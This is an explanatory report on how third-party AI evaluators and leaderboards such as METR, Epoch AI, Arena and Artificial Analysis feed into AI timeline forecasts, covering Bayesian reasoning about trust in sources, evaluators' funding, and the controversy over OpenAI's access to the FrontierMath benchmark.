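# Third-party AI evaluators and leaderboards as sources of evidence for AI timelines

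## What do third-party AI evaluators do, and why do forecasters rely on them?

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models built by others and publish the results. The models come from labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that develop frontier AI. Most evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and some publish leaderboards, which rank models by score. Software buyers, journalists and governments read these results, as do people who make timeline forecasts, which estimate when AI will reach a given milestone. Examples of milestones are AI that can replace the best human AI researchers and transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

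### What a lab reports at launch

A lab that releases a model usually publishes a report with a table of benchmark scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected these tables from five releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese labs Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. It included only the benchmarks that at least two of the reports cited, on the assumption that a test several labs choose independently is significant evidence.

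Readers have reason to discount such a table. A lab can publish only the benchmarks on which its model does well, as *GardenBench* (2026) points out, and outside researchers have sometimes obtained lower scores than the lab did. Outsiders also often can't tell why a lab left a test out. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic reported no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They may have omitted MMLU because several frontier models already score above 90 on it, so it barely separates them. But a lab might also drop a test because of its cost, or because the result would look bad. Whatever the reason, the omission makes a forecaster's work harder, because drawing a trend requires scores from the same test for many models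 over several years.

The lab also chooses the prompts, tools, computing budget and surrounding software used in the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the settings needed to reproduce it. At least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers provided none of these settings and the outside parties provided only 16.6% of them.

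The same audit found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so nearly all published scores have no second result to compare against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the groups. Two honest teams can get different numbers by using different setups, so these gaps don't show that labs inflate their scores.

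Finally, the lab decides which results to show, and sometimes which model to run on each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A buyer who took those results to describe a single product would have been misled, even if every score was accurate.

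### Who does the measuring

**Epoch AI** began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models, and became an organisation in April 2022. Its seven founders set out to clarify when and how transformative AI would be developed, so its work was close to forecasting from the start. It now describes itself as a neutral, data-first research nonprofit. It operated under another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, until early 2025, when it became an independent charity with its own board. It maintains databases on chips, data centres and models, runs benchmarks, and builds its own, including the mathematics test FrontierMath. In October 2025 it launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates models' capabilities on a single scale. The index uses at least four benchmark scores per model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks (Epoch AI, 2026 annual report).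 Grants pay for most of Epoch's work, and its *Funders* page also lists labs among its paying clients.

**METR** (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded in 2022. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Forecasters know METR mainly for the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR published the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It also publishes risk assessments and incident investigations. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses free model access from them.

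**LMArena** started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, that grew out of LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported that the founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025 and promised to keep the site neutral. In January 2026 the company shortened the site's name to Arena and said it had more than 5 million users a month. The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer. This is useful for choosing a chatbot, but it is only loosely connected to whether AI can automate research.

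**Artificial Analysis** is a private company that Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began as a project in 2023. Hill-Smith had been building a legal assistant and found it hard to choose a model, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. The company measures models' speed and price as well as their ability. Its best-known product is the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each given a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under standard conditions, which removes much of the lab's control over the setup. Labs still have some control because the company uses their recommended temperature, a setting that controls randomness, if they give one.

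**Academic replicators** are university groups, often with co-authors in companies and nonprofits, who re-test or audit published claims and report the results in papers. They have no common legal form. Reuel and colleagues audited the record of scores through the EvalEval Coalition, one of the more organised efforts, with contributors from Stanford, Edinburgh, ETH Zurich and IBM Research, among others. Running the models again takes more money and computing than such an audit, and a paper can easily appear after the lab has replaced the model.

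These groups overlap with one another and with the forecasters. Ajeya Cotra wrote a well-known 2020 forecast that estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by comparison with the brain. She now works at METR, and in January 2026 she was on Epoch's board. METR has paid Epoch to develop a software-engineering benchmark. A METR researcher also published a simplified version of a leading forecasting model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). These ties aren't improper, and the field is small, but they make agreement between METR, Epoch and a forecaster weaker evidence than agreement between people who had never worked together.

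### From a measurement to a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model* (2025) in December 2025. One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *AI Futures Model* used METR's time horizon to estimate when this milestone would be reached. The group considered surveys of experts, revenue trends and comparisons with the human brain, and judged METR's task suite the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

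METR runs a model on tasks with known human completion times and reports a single task length, the model's horizon. This horizon is added to a chart of models going back to 2019. The forecasters extend the trend and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the simplest version, the forecast is the date when the trend line reaches that length.

The full model bends the line down where growth in chips and investment may slow, and up where AI speeds up AI research. The horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. To account for these effects, the model uses "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The measurements come from METR, but the forecasters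 choose the required horizon and the shape of the curve largely by judgement.

By August 2026 the group was unhappy with that division of labour. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". They said nobody knew what time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. People also disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend should curve upward, and reasonable choices about the curve led to vastly different dates. Neither complaint was about METR's accuracy. The group kept the time horizon as an input and added two others, coding uplift and revenue.

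Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading labs. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. In their simple version, if *U* is today's uplift, *A* the uplift at the milestone and *T* the doubling time, then

time to Automated Coder = *T* × log₂[(*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

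The evidence for today's uplift came from sources that a sceptic would trust to very different degrees. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR now lists among its technical staff, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. The table varies today's uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers fixed.

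| Uplift in August 2026 | Origin of the figure | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR study, low end | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR study, high end | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

The extremes are two and a half years apart, and the whole gap comes from which report the reader believes. (The METR figures date from February 2026, so using them as August values makes the later dates somewhat too late.)

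The doubling time depends even more on Anthropic. The figure from its staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened that to roughly 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. They accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the benefit, but argued that a steady bias would mostly not affect the growth rate. That argument is reasonable if the surveys are comparable, but the AI Futures Project says in a footnote that the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. Part of the rise may therefore come from the change of method.

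For the revenue input, the forecasters fit a curve that relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its model's ECI score. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points. They extend the curve to guess what such a company's revenue would be when it reached an Automated Coder. Epoch supplies the capability scale, and the revenue figures are the companies' own. Sales are harder to fake than a benchmark score, but they depend on many things besides capability, including prices and how much computing power goes to customers.

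The forecasters gave the uplift method the most weight. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found mildly encouraging. That agreement should count for somewhat less because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own parameters. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views.

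### What a reader has to trust

Behind any evaluator's number there are three separate things to believe, and a reader can accept one while doubting another.

**Execution** is whether the measurement happened as described, on the stated model and with the stated setup. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data for its time horizon estimates, so an outsider can check at least the calculations, but almost nobody outside Anthropic can check what its engineers wrote in a survey.

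**Selection** is whether the published results fairly represent everything the evaluator or the lab could have published. It is the obvious worry about a lab's launch table, but it also applies to evaluators. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR measures some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited. If the missing models differ from the rest, the trend will be wrong even if every published measurement is accurate.

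**Relevance** is whether a test provides much evidence about transformative AI. An honest score on short, tidy coding tasks might be weak evidence that an AI could run a research programme. Both of the "huge weaknesses" that Lifland and colleagues named are problems of relevance, so auditing METR would not fix them. Their move towards uplift improved relevance, since a speedup inside a lab is much closer to what they want to predict, but it weakened execution, because the most striking figures came from a lab's own staff.

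An evaluator's independence mainly affects how evaluations are carried out and selected. Forecasters who trust METR and Epoch completely can still make different forecasts. In August 2026, the three forecasters had the same evidence and the same model, but their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

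## When can an intermediary bring people with different trust closer together?

Two people can read the same lab report and reach different forecasts because one trusts labs more than the other. An outside evaluator might reduce this disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement probably had another cause, since they shared their evidence. Even when distrust of labs is the cause, an evaluator can widen the disagreement, and simple probability theory shows when.

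### Two forecasters and one lab report

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A report with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the hypothesis unchanged.

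In an invented case, two forecasters each give fast AI progress a 30% chance (odds of 0.43), and then a lab reports a strong result. The trusting forecaster thinks such a report is three times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. The doubter thinks the lab would find something impressive to publish in either case, with a 90% chance if progress is fast and an 85% chance if it is slow. The doubter's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. An evaluator then tests the model and confirms the result.

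| Stage | Trusting forecaster | Doubter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| After the lab's report | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| After confirmation, if both give the evaluator a ratio of 4 | 84% | 64% | 19 |
| After confirmation, if the doubter gives it only 1.1 | 84% | 33% | 50 |

(The gaps use unrounded figures.) The same confirmation either narrows the disagreement a little or doubles it. The narrowing is slow because, when both forecasters use a ratio of 4, the trusting forecaster's odds stay 2.8 times the doubter's. The gap in percentage points shrinks only because probabilities bunch together near 100%. A second confirmation of the same strength would take the two forecasters to 95% and 88%.

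In both outcomes, the forecasters treat the confirmation as fresh evidence of fast progress. But an evaluator can also verify only that the lab's result was genuine and fairly chosen. If it removed all doubt on that point, the trusting forecaster would learn nothing new and stay at 56%. The doubter could then use the ratio of 3 and would also arrive at 56%.

The doubter's weak ratio doesn't require a belief that labs usually lie. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive a formula for a rational person who only partly trusts a source. Such a person replaces the stated probability of a report with

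*τ* × (stated probability) + (1 − *τ*) × (alternative probability),

where *τ* is the degree of trust, from 0 to 1, and the alternative is whatever else might have produced the report. Suppose an honest process would yield the lab's strong result 90% of the time if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, while a lab set on impressing people would yield it 90% of the time regardless. Complete trust then gives the ratio of 3, 90% trust gives 2.5, and 50% trust gives 1.5. The doubter's 1.06 corresponds to about 8% trust. In this set-up a person with 90% trust can never give a report a ratio above 10, however decisive the test would be if honest.

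Surprising reports suffer more from partial trust. Noor and Yang's example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam. To put numbers on it, imagine a reader with 50% trust who thinks a dishonest process would produce a given claim 10% of the time. If an honest process would produce the claim 30% of the time under fast progress and 10% under slow progress, the reader's ratio is 2. If those figures are 3% and 1%, it is only 1.2. A lab that announces a spectacular leap may therefore persuade doubters less than one that announces an ordinary improvement. (Strong enough distrust can even reverse the update, under the kind of formula used in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018).)

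### When a second opinion adds nothing

A forecaster who has already read the lab's report should ask how much the evaluator adds to it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between experts, works this out for any two sources that agree. If the lab and the evaluator both support hypothesis *H*, their combined likelihood ratio is

[P(lab | *H*) / P(lab | not *H*)] × [P(evaluator | lab, *H*) / P(evaluator | lab, not *H*)].

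The left-hand factor is the lab's own ratio, and the right-hand factor is the evaluator's contribution. If the evaluator always repeats the lab, it contributes 1/1. If it agrees with the lab 80% of the time, whether the lab is right or wrong, it contributes 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Further reports help only if the evaluator is more likely to agree with the lab when the lab is right, so its errors must be at least partly independent of the lab's.

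This is why an evaluator that never contradicts labs is uninformative. An evaluator's confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 4 if, for example, it confirmed strong lab reports 80% of the time when progress is fast and 20% when it is slow. Contradicting labs at random wouldn't help, because the contradictions have to fall mainly on wrong claims.

An evaluator's failure to confirm a report can also move a doubter who would barely respond to a confirmation. Suppose the doubter's ratio is 1.1 because they believe the evaluator confirms 88% of strong reports if progress is fast and 80% if it is slow. A failure to confirm then has a ratio of 12/20, or 0.6, and lowers the doubter's probability of fast progress from 31% to 21%. The trusting forecaster, who expects failures 20% of the time under fast progress and 80% under slow, drops from 56% to 24%. The gap between them shrinks from 25 percentage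 points to 3.

A long run of agreement can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13%. The model adds a small chance that the police have botched the line-up, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If that chance is 1%, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If it is 0.01%, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because agreement among that many makes a botched line-up more likely.

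The analogy with evaluators is imperfect. Unanimity looks suspicious in the line-up because honest witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person. But if labs' published scores are mostly accurate, an honest evaluator would confirm nearly all of them, so a record of confirming every score would be weak evidence against the evaluator. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest re-tests disagree with published scores, and Reuel and colleagues' audit suggests that they disagree fairly often.

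Goldman describes two ways for a source to be partly independent. It can bypass the original source, as an evaluator does when it tests a model on its own questions. Or it can examine the original source's reasons and agree only if it finds no flaws, as an evaluator does when it reviews a lab's internal evidence. The second way works less well if the lab chooses what the evaluator sees.

The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many experts are on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. One plausible exception is a follower who chooses carefully whom to follow. If an evaluator endorsed only labs whose earlier claims had survived checking, a newcomer could learn something from its endorsement even without a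 new test. A forecaster who already knew the labs' records would learn much less, so Goldman's warning still applies to most people who make timeline forecasts.

### How an outsider can judge an evaluator

Few readers can repeat METR's tests, so most have to judge METR instead. Goldman's paper is about this position, in which a novice with no reliable opinion of their own has to decide which expert to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence:

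- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

Novices often can't check an expert's technical premises, but they can follow a dispute. If one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some sign of who knows more, although Goldman warns that polished debaters can look better informed than they are. An evaluator that publishes its data therefore helps even readers who never look at it, because critics can use the data to argue in public.

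Agreement and credentials are both weaker evidence when the people behind them are not independent. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, since the people who award it approve of candidates who share their methods and basic beliefs. In a field as small as AI evaluation, an endorsement may come from a former colleague or someone who funds the same work.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the difference may be because companies sponsored studies of drugs they expected to do well. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating its findings to attract funding, because outsiders have trouble detecting it. AI evaluators may be prone to such a bias even if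 they take no money from labs. Their work probably attracts more attention and grants when AI seems to be advancing quickly, which is also the impression labs want to give.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. A layperson in 2000 could not check it, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day could. If someone's earlier predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer expertise without sharing it. Other people can check an evaluator's measurements within months, once they have access to the same model. But transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of correctly inferring its date from benchmark scores. A good record is therefore evidence that an evaluator measures well, but little evidence that its measurements help predict when transformative AI will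 arrive.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have good reason to assess the experts instead of trying to settle the issue themselves, but doubts that this will reliably give them better justified judgements. The objection applies less to professional forecasters, who understand enough to check some of an evaluator's work directly, than to the journalists and officials who read their forecasts.

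### Why more data may not produce agreement

A result published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 gives some reason to expect differences in trust to fade as evidence accumulates. Two people will eventually agree, however different their starting beliefs, if they see the same endless series of informative signals, neither has ruled out the truth, and both know how the signals relate to it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that the result depends heavily on the last condition.

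Their main example translates easily to AI. Suppose progress is either fast or slow, and each new benchmark result either beats expectations or doesn't. In the standard version, both forecasters know that 75% of results will beat expectations if progress is fast and 25% if it is slow. After enough results, both can tell from the observed share whether progress is fast or slow.

The forecasters could instead each be slightly unsure. One is almost certain that the share will be within half a point of 75% if progress is fast, or of 25% if it is slow. The other expects 77% or 23%, with the same precision. Each also allows a tiny chance that the results are unrelated to the pace of progress. If the share settles at 75%, the first forecaster concludes that progress is fast. Chance can't explain a two-point miss in an endless series, so the second decides that the results were uninformative and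 returns to their initial belief. If they initially gave fast progress probabilities of one third and two thirds, their final beliefs will differ by at least a third whatever the share is. Before seeing the results, each also expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

The result holds however small the initial doubt is, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also stresses. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors looking for nuclear residue. Residue at three sites would suggest a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments. Similarly, if a model suddenly scored 100% on every benchmark, a reader might suspect contamination, meaning that the training data included test questions or answers.

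The theorem shows that some very small doubt can produce lasting disagreement, but it doesn't establish whether any particular doubt will. In one family of cases, the outcome depends on how the forecasters treat results far from what they expected. They end up agreeing if their uncertainty has thin tails, as in a normal distribution, but not if it has fat tails, as in a Pareto distribution. Fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure how uncertain they should be.

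Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubt is small enough, beliefs converge and stay close for a long period before they separate. In one numerical example, the expected disagreement between people who knew the relevant probabilities to about three decimal places began to grow rapidly only after some 30 observations. Timeline forecasters work with a limited number of frontier models and care about the next few years, so the period when beliefs are close may matter more to them than the eventual outcome.

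Their more immediate problem is that they disagree widely about what the signals mean. Even if they all trusted every measurement, measuring the time horizons of another ten models wouldn't show which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### Four conditions for narrowing the gap

An evaluator is likely to bring trusting and doubting readers closer together if its errors are independent, its selection is fair, its evidence is visible and both sides trust it.

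Errors are not independent if, for example, the lab and the evaluator use the same contaminated benchmark, because both will get the same inflated score. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller set of independent ones. Under a standard formula, *n* equally accurate estimates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above 2.

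Fair selection matters even if every published number is correct. Suppose a new model beats expectations on a test 60% of the time if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 2. A lab runs ten such tests, with independent results, and publishes only one success. It will almost always have a success to publish if progress is fast, and 97% of the time if progress is slow, so the ratio falls to 1.03. An evaluator that re-runs only the published test will confirm the result but won't correct for the selection. To do that, it needs to choose the tests itself or see all ten results, and it has to publish its own findings however they turn out.

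Readers can sometimes correct for selective reporting. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* that if many researchers are working on a topic and few results emerge, readers may infer that most results were insignificant. This works only if readers know roughly how many results could have reached them, which is a reason for evaluators to announce their tests in advance.

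The same paper shows why the evidence should be visible. It models a message that passes along a chain of people, each of whom may get it wrong. If each person has a 10% chance of turning good news into bad and a 10% chance of turning bad news into good, then after one step a reader is 80 percentage points more likely to hear good news when the original news was good than when it was bad. The difference falls to 51 points after three steps and 11 after ten. Readers who know the error rates exactly can make up for this by consulting enough separate chains. But if they are even slightly unsure which kind of error is more common, readers at the end of very long chains learn almost nothing, however many chains they consult. People at different distances from the source can therefore disagree permanently, even if they started with the same beliefs and reason perfectly.

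A forecaster who reads an evaluator's test data is much closer to the source than one who reads a news story about a lab's summary of the evaluation. But labs can train on published questions, so evaluators keep some in a holdout set that labs don't see. This secrecy helps keep errors independent, but it also means forecasters can see less of the evidence.

Shared trust is the most demanding condition. In the worked example, the trusting forecaster gives the evaluator a ratio of 4, and the gap will grow unless the doubter gives it at least 3.1. Suppose the doubter fears that the evaluator would confirm 80% of strong reports whatever the truth. By Noor and Yang's formula, a ratio of 3.1 then requires about 91% trust. With 80% trust, the doubter would rise from 31% to 53% but end up further from the trusting forecaster than before. The requirement is much weaker if the evaluator only verifies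 something the trusting forecaster already assumed, such as that the lab ran its test as described. The trusting forecaster then stays at 56%, and even a doubter who gives the evaluator a ratio of 1.1 moves slightly closer.

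## Who pays the evaluators, and what do the payers get?

People who distrust an evaluator usually cite its sources of income first. A payer might want a more favorable score, a choice in which tests get built, or a look at the questions before its rivals see them. METR, Epoch, Artificial Analysis and LMArena get their income in different ways, so they are exposed to different kinds of influence.

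### Donors, clients and investors

METR is funded by donations, none of them from AI companies. Its first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

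METR was once open to donations from individual lab employees, provided that the donors weren't senior decision-makers and that such donations stayed below half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The old rule could have created a conflict of interest, because lab employees often own shares in their employer and could in principle have supplied almost half of METR's budget. But the new rule removes a possible source of funding, and METR needs a lot of money to compete with the labs' salaries for staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that each of its three main research programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

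Labs give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that tokens are the main thing labs sell, so an organisation that accepts millions of dollars' worth isn't independent. The dollar figure is a guess, but the objection has some merit. Any evaluator needs access to a model to test it, but free tokens for METR's other work are closer to a subsidy, which a lab could withdraw after an unwelcome report. Gyges gives no example of a lab doing this. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the assessments they affect.

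Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. The amounts it lists from 2022 to October 2026 total about $50 million. About 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. A donor that important could influence which questions Epoch studies without asking for a particular answer.

Labs pay Epoch for specific pieces of work:

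| Lab | Year | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark |
| OpenAI | 2024/25 | Developing FrontierMath |
| Google DeepMind | 2024/25 | Joint report |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Audit of FrontierMath's data |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems |

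Epoch doesn't list the fees, and it may leave out engagements under $30,000, so an outsider can't calculate how much of its income comes from labs. When Epoch chooses partners, it considers whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise companies. It also works for investors, including Bridgewater and Sequoia, and for government bodies.

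Epoch invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means Epoch gains financially if investors become more optimistic about AI, and its own data may influence them. Because Epoch is a small nonprofit, its effect on the price of a diversified portfolio is probably tiny.

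Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its data for $417 a month per seat. Larger organisations negotiate contracts that can include private benchmarking of models and hardware. Under the company's independence policy, providers can't pay for results, changes to its methods or a listing. The policy still allows labs to buy subscriptions and private benchmarking, so readers have to trust that the company keeps its sales separate from its ratings.

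LMArena has raised far more than the nonprofits. Its seed round in May 2025 brought in $100 million, according to Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round*. a16z's *Investing in LMArena* names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, the University of California's investment arm, as founding investors. LMArena raised a second round in January 2026, which Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) puts at $150 million, at a company valuation of $1.7 billion. Felicis and UC Investments led that round, and Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed and others joined it. Some of these investors also own stakes in labs that LMArena ranks. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

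The company's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 that sells labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how users respond to their models. Annualised revenue was $30 million in December. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, says in *$100M in eight months* that it passed $100 million within eight months of the launch. He calls the platform free and independent and says it works with labs "transparently and openly".

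The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's customers pay for what they use rather than subscribing, so an unhappy lab could stop ordering. The article also quotes Angelopoulos as saying that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback for improving models. A lab can therefore pay Arena to learn what users like, adjust its model, and then cite the model's position on Arena's public leaderboard at launch. This would give paying labs an advantage even if Arena favoured no one.

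### What OpenAI bought with FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished and extremely hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed under non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or write them up in common online editors. Many people took this secrecy to mean that no lab would see the questions. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. A revised version of Epoch's paper appeared the same day with a line thanking OpenAI for its support, which was the first public disclosure that OpenAI was involved.

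Critics noticed the new line, and in January 2025 Epoch explained the arrangement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.)

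Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the launch of o3. Even then, it disclosed only the partnership and didn't explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. So for its money, OpenAI got a hard test that it, unlike other labs, could run in-house whenever it liked, and some control over when the public learned of its involvement.

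The mathematicians had the strongest complaint, because many didn't know that a lab would get their work, and some would have refused to take part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologised publicly. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder or disclosing OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to do so. The contract became a weaker excuse when Epoch later admitted that it had never been barred from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was the sponsor, and it had told only some of them.

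A second complaint was about what OpenAI could do with the problems. Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. Critics replied that Epoch should get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise and labs sometimes train on test data without noticing. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, it could run the test repeatedly on small experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score. This could speed up OpenAI's research, and it could gradually fit OpenAI's models to FrontierMath, so that their scores overstated their general mathematical ability.

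The holdout set was meant to address this, but it wasn't ready. Besiroglu at first said it already allowed Epoch to verify OpenAI's results. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified the 25% score. Epoch wrote in its formal statement that it was "finalizing" the set. So when OpenAI announced its score, nobody outside the company had checked it on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

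Even a finished holdout of 50 problems could detect only large inflation in scores. A model with a true solve rate of 25% would score between about 13% and 37% on the holdout 95% of the time. A drop from 25% to 18% on the holdout could therefore easily be chance, though a drop to 5% would be alarming. OpenAI was also to receive the holdout questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

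Epoch defended the arrangement partly on practical grounds, saying that hundreds of research-level problems are expensive to produce and that it had approached several potential funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. It also argued that labs benefit from uncontaminated tests, because without them they can't tell how good their models are. Glazer thought the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test, which it later did.

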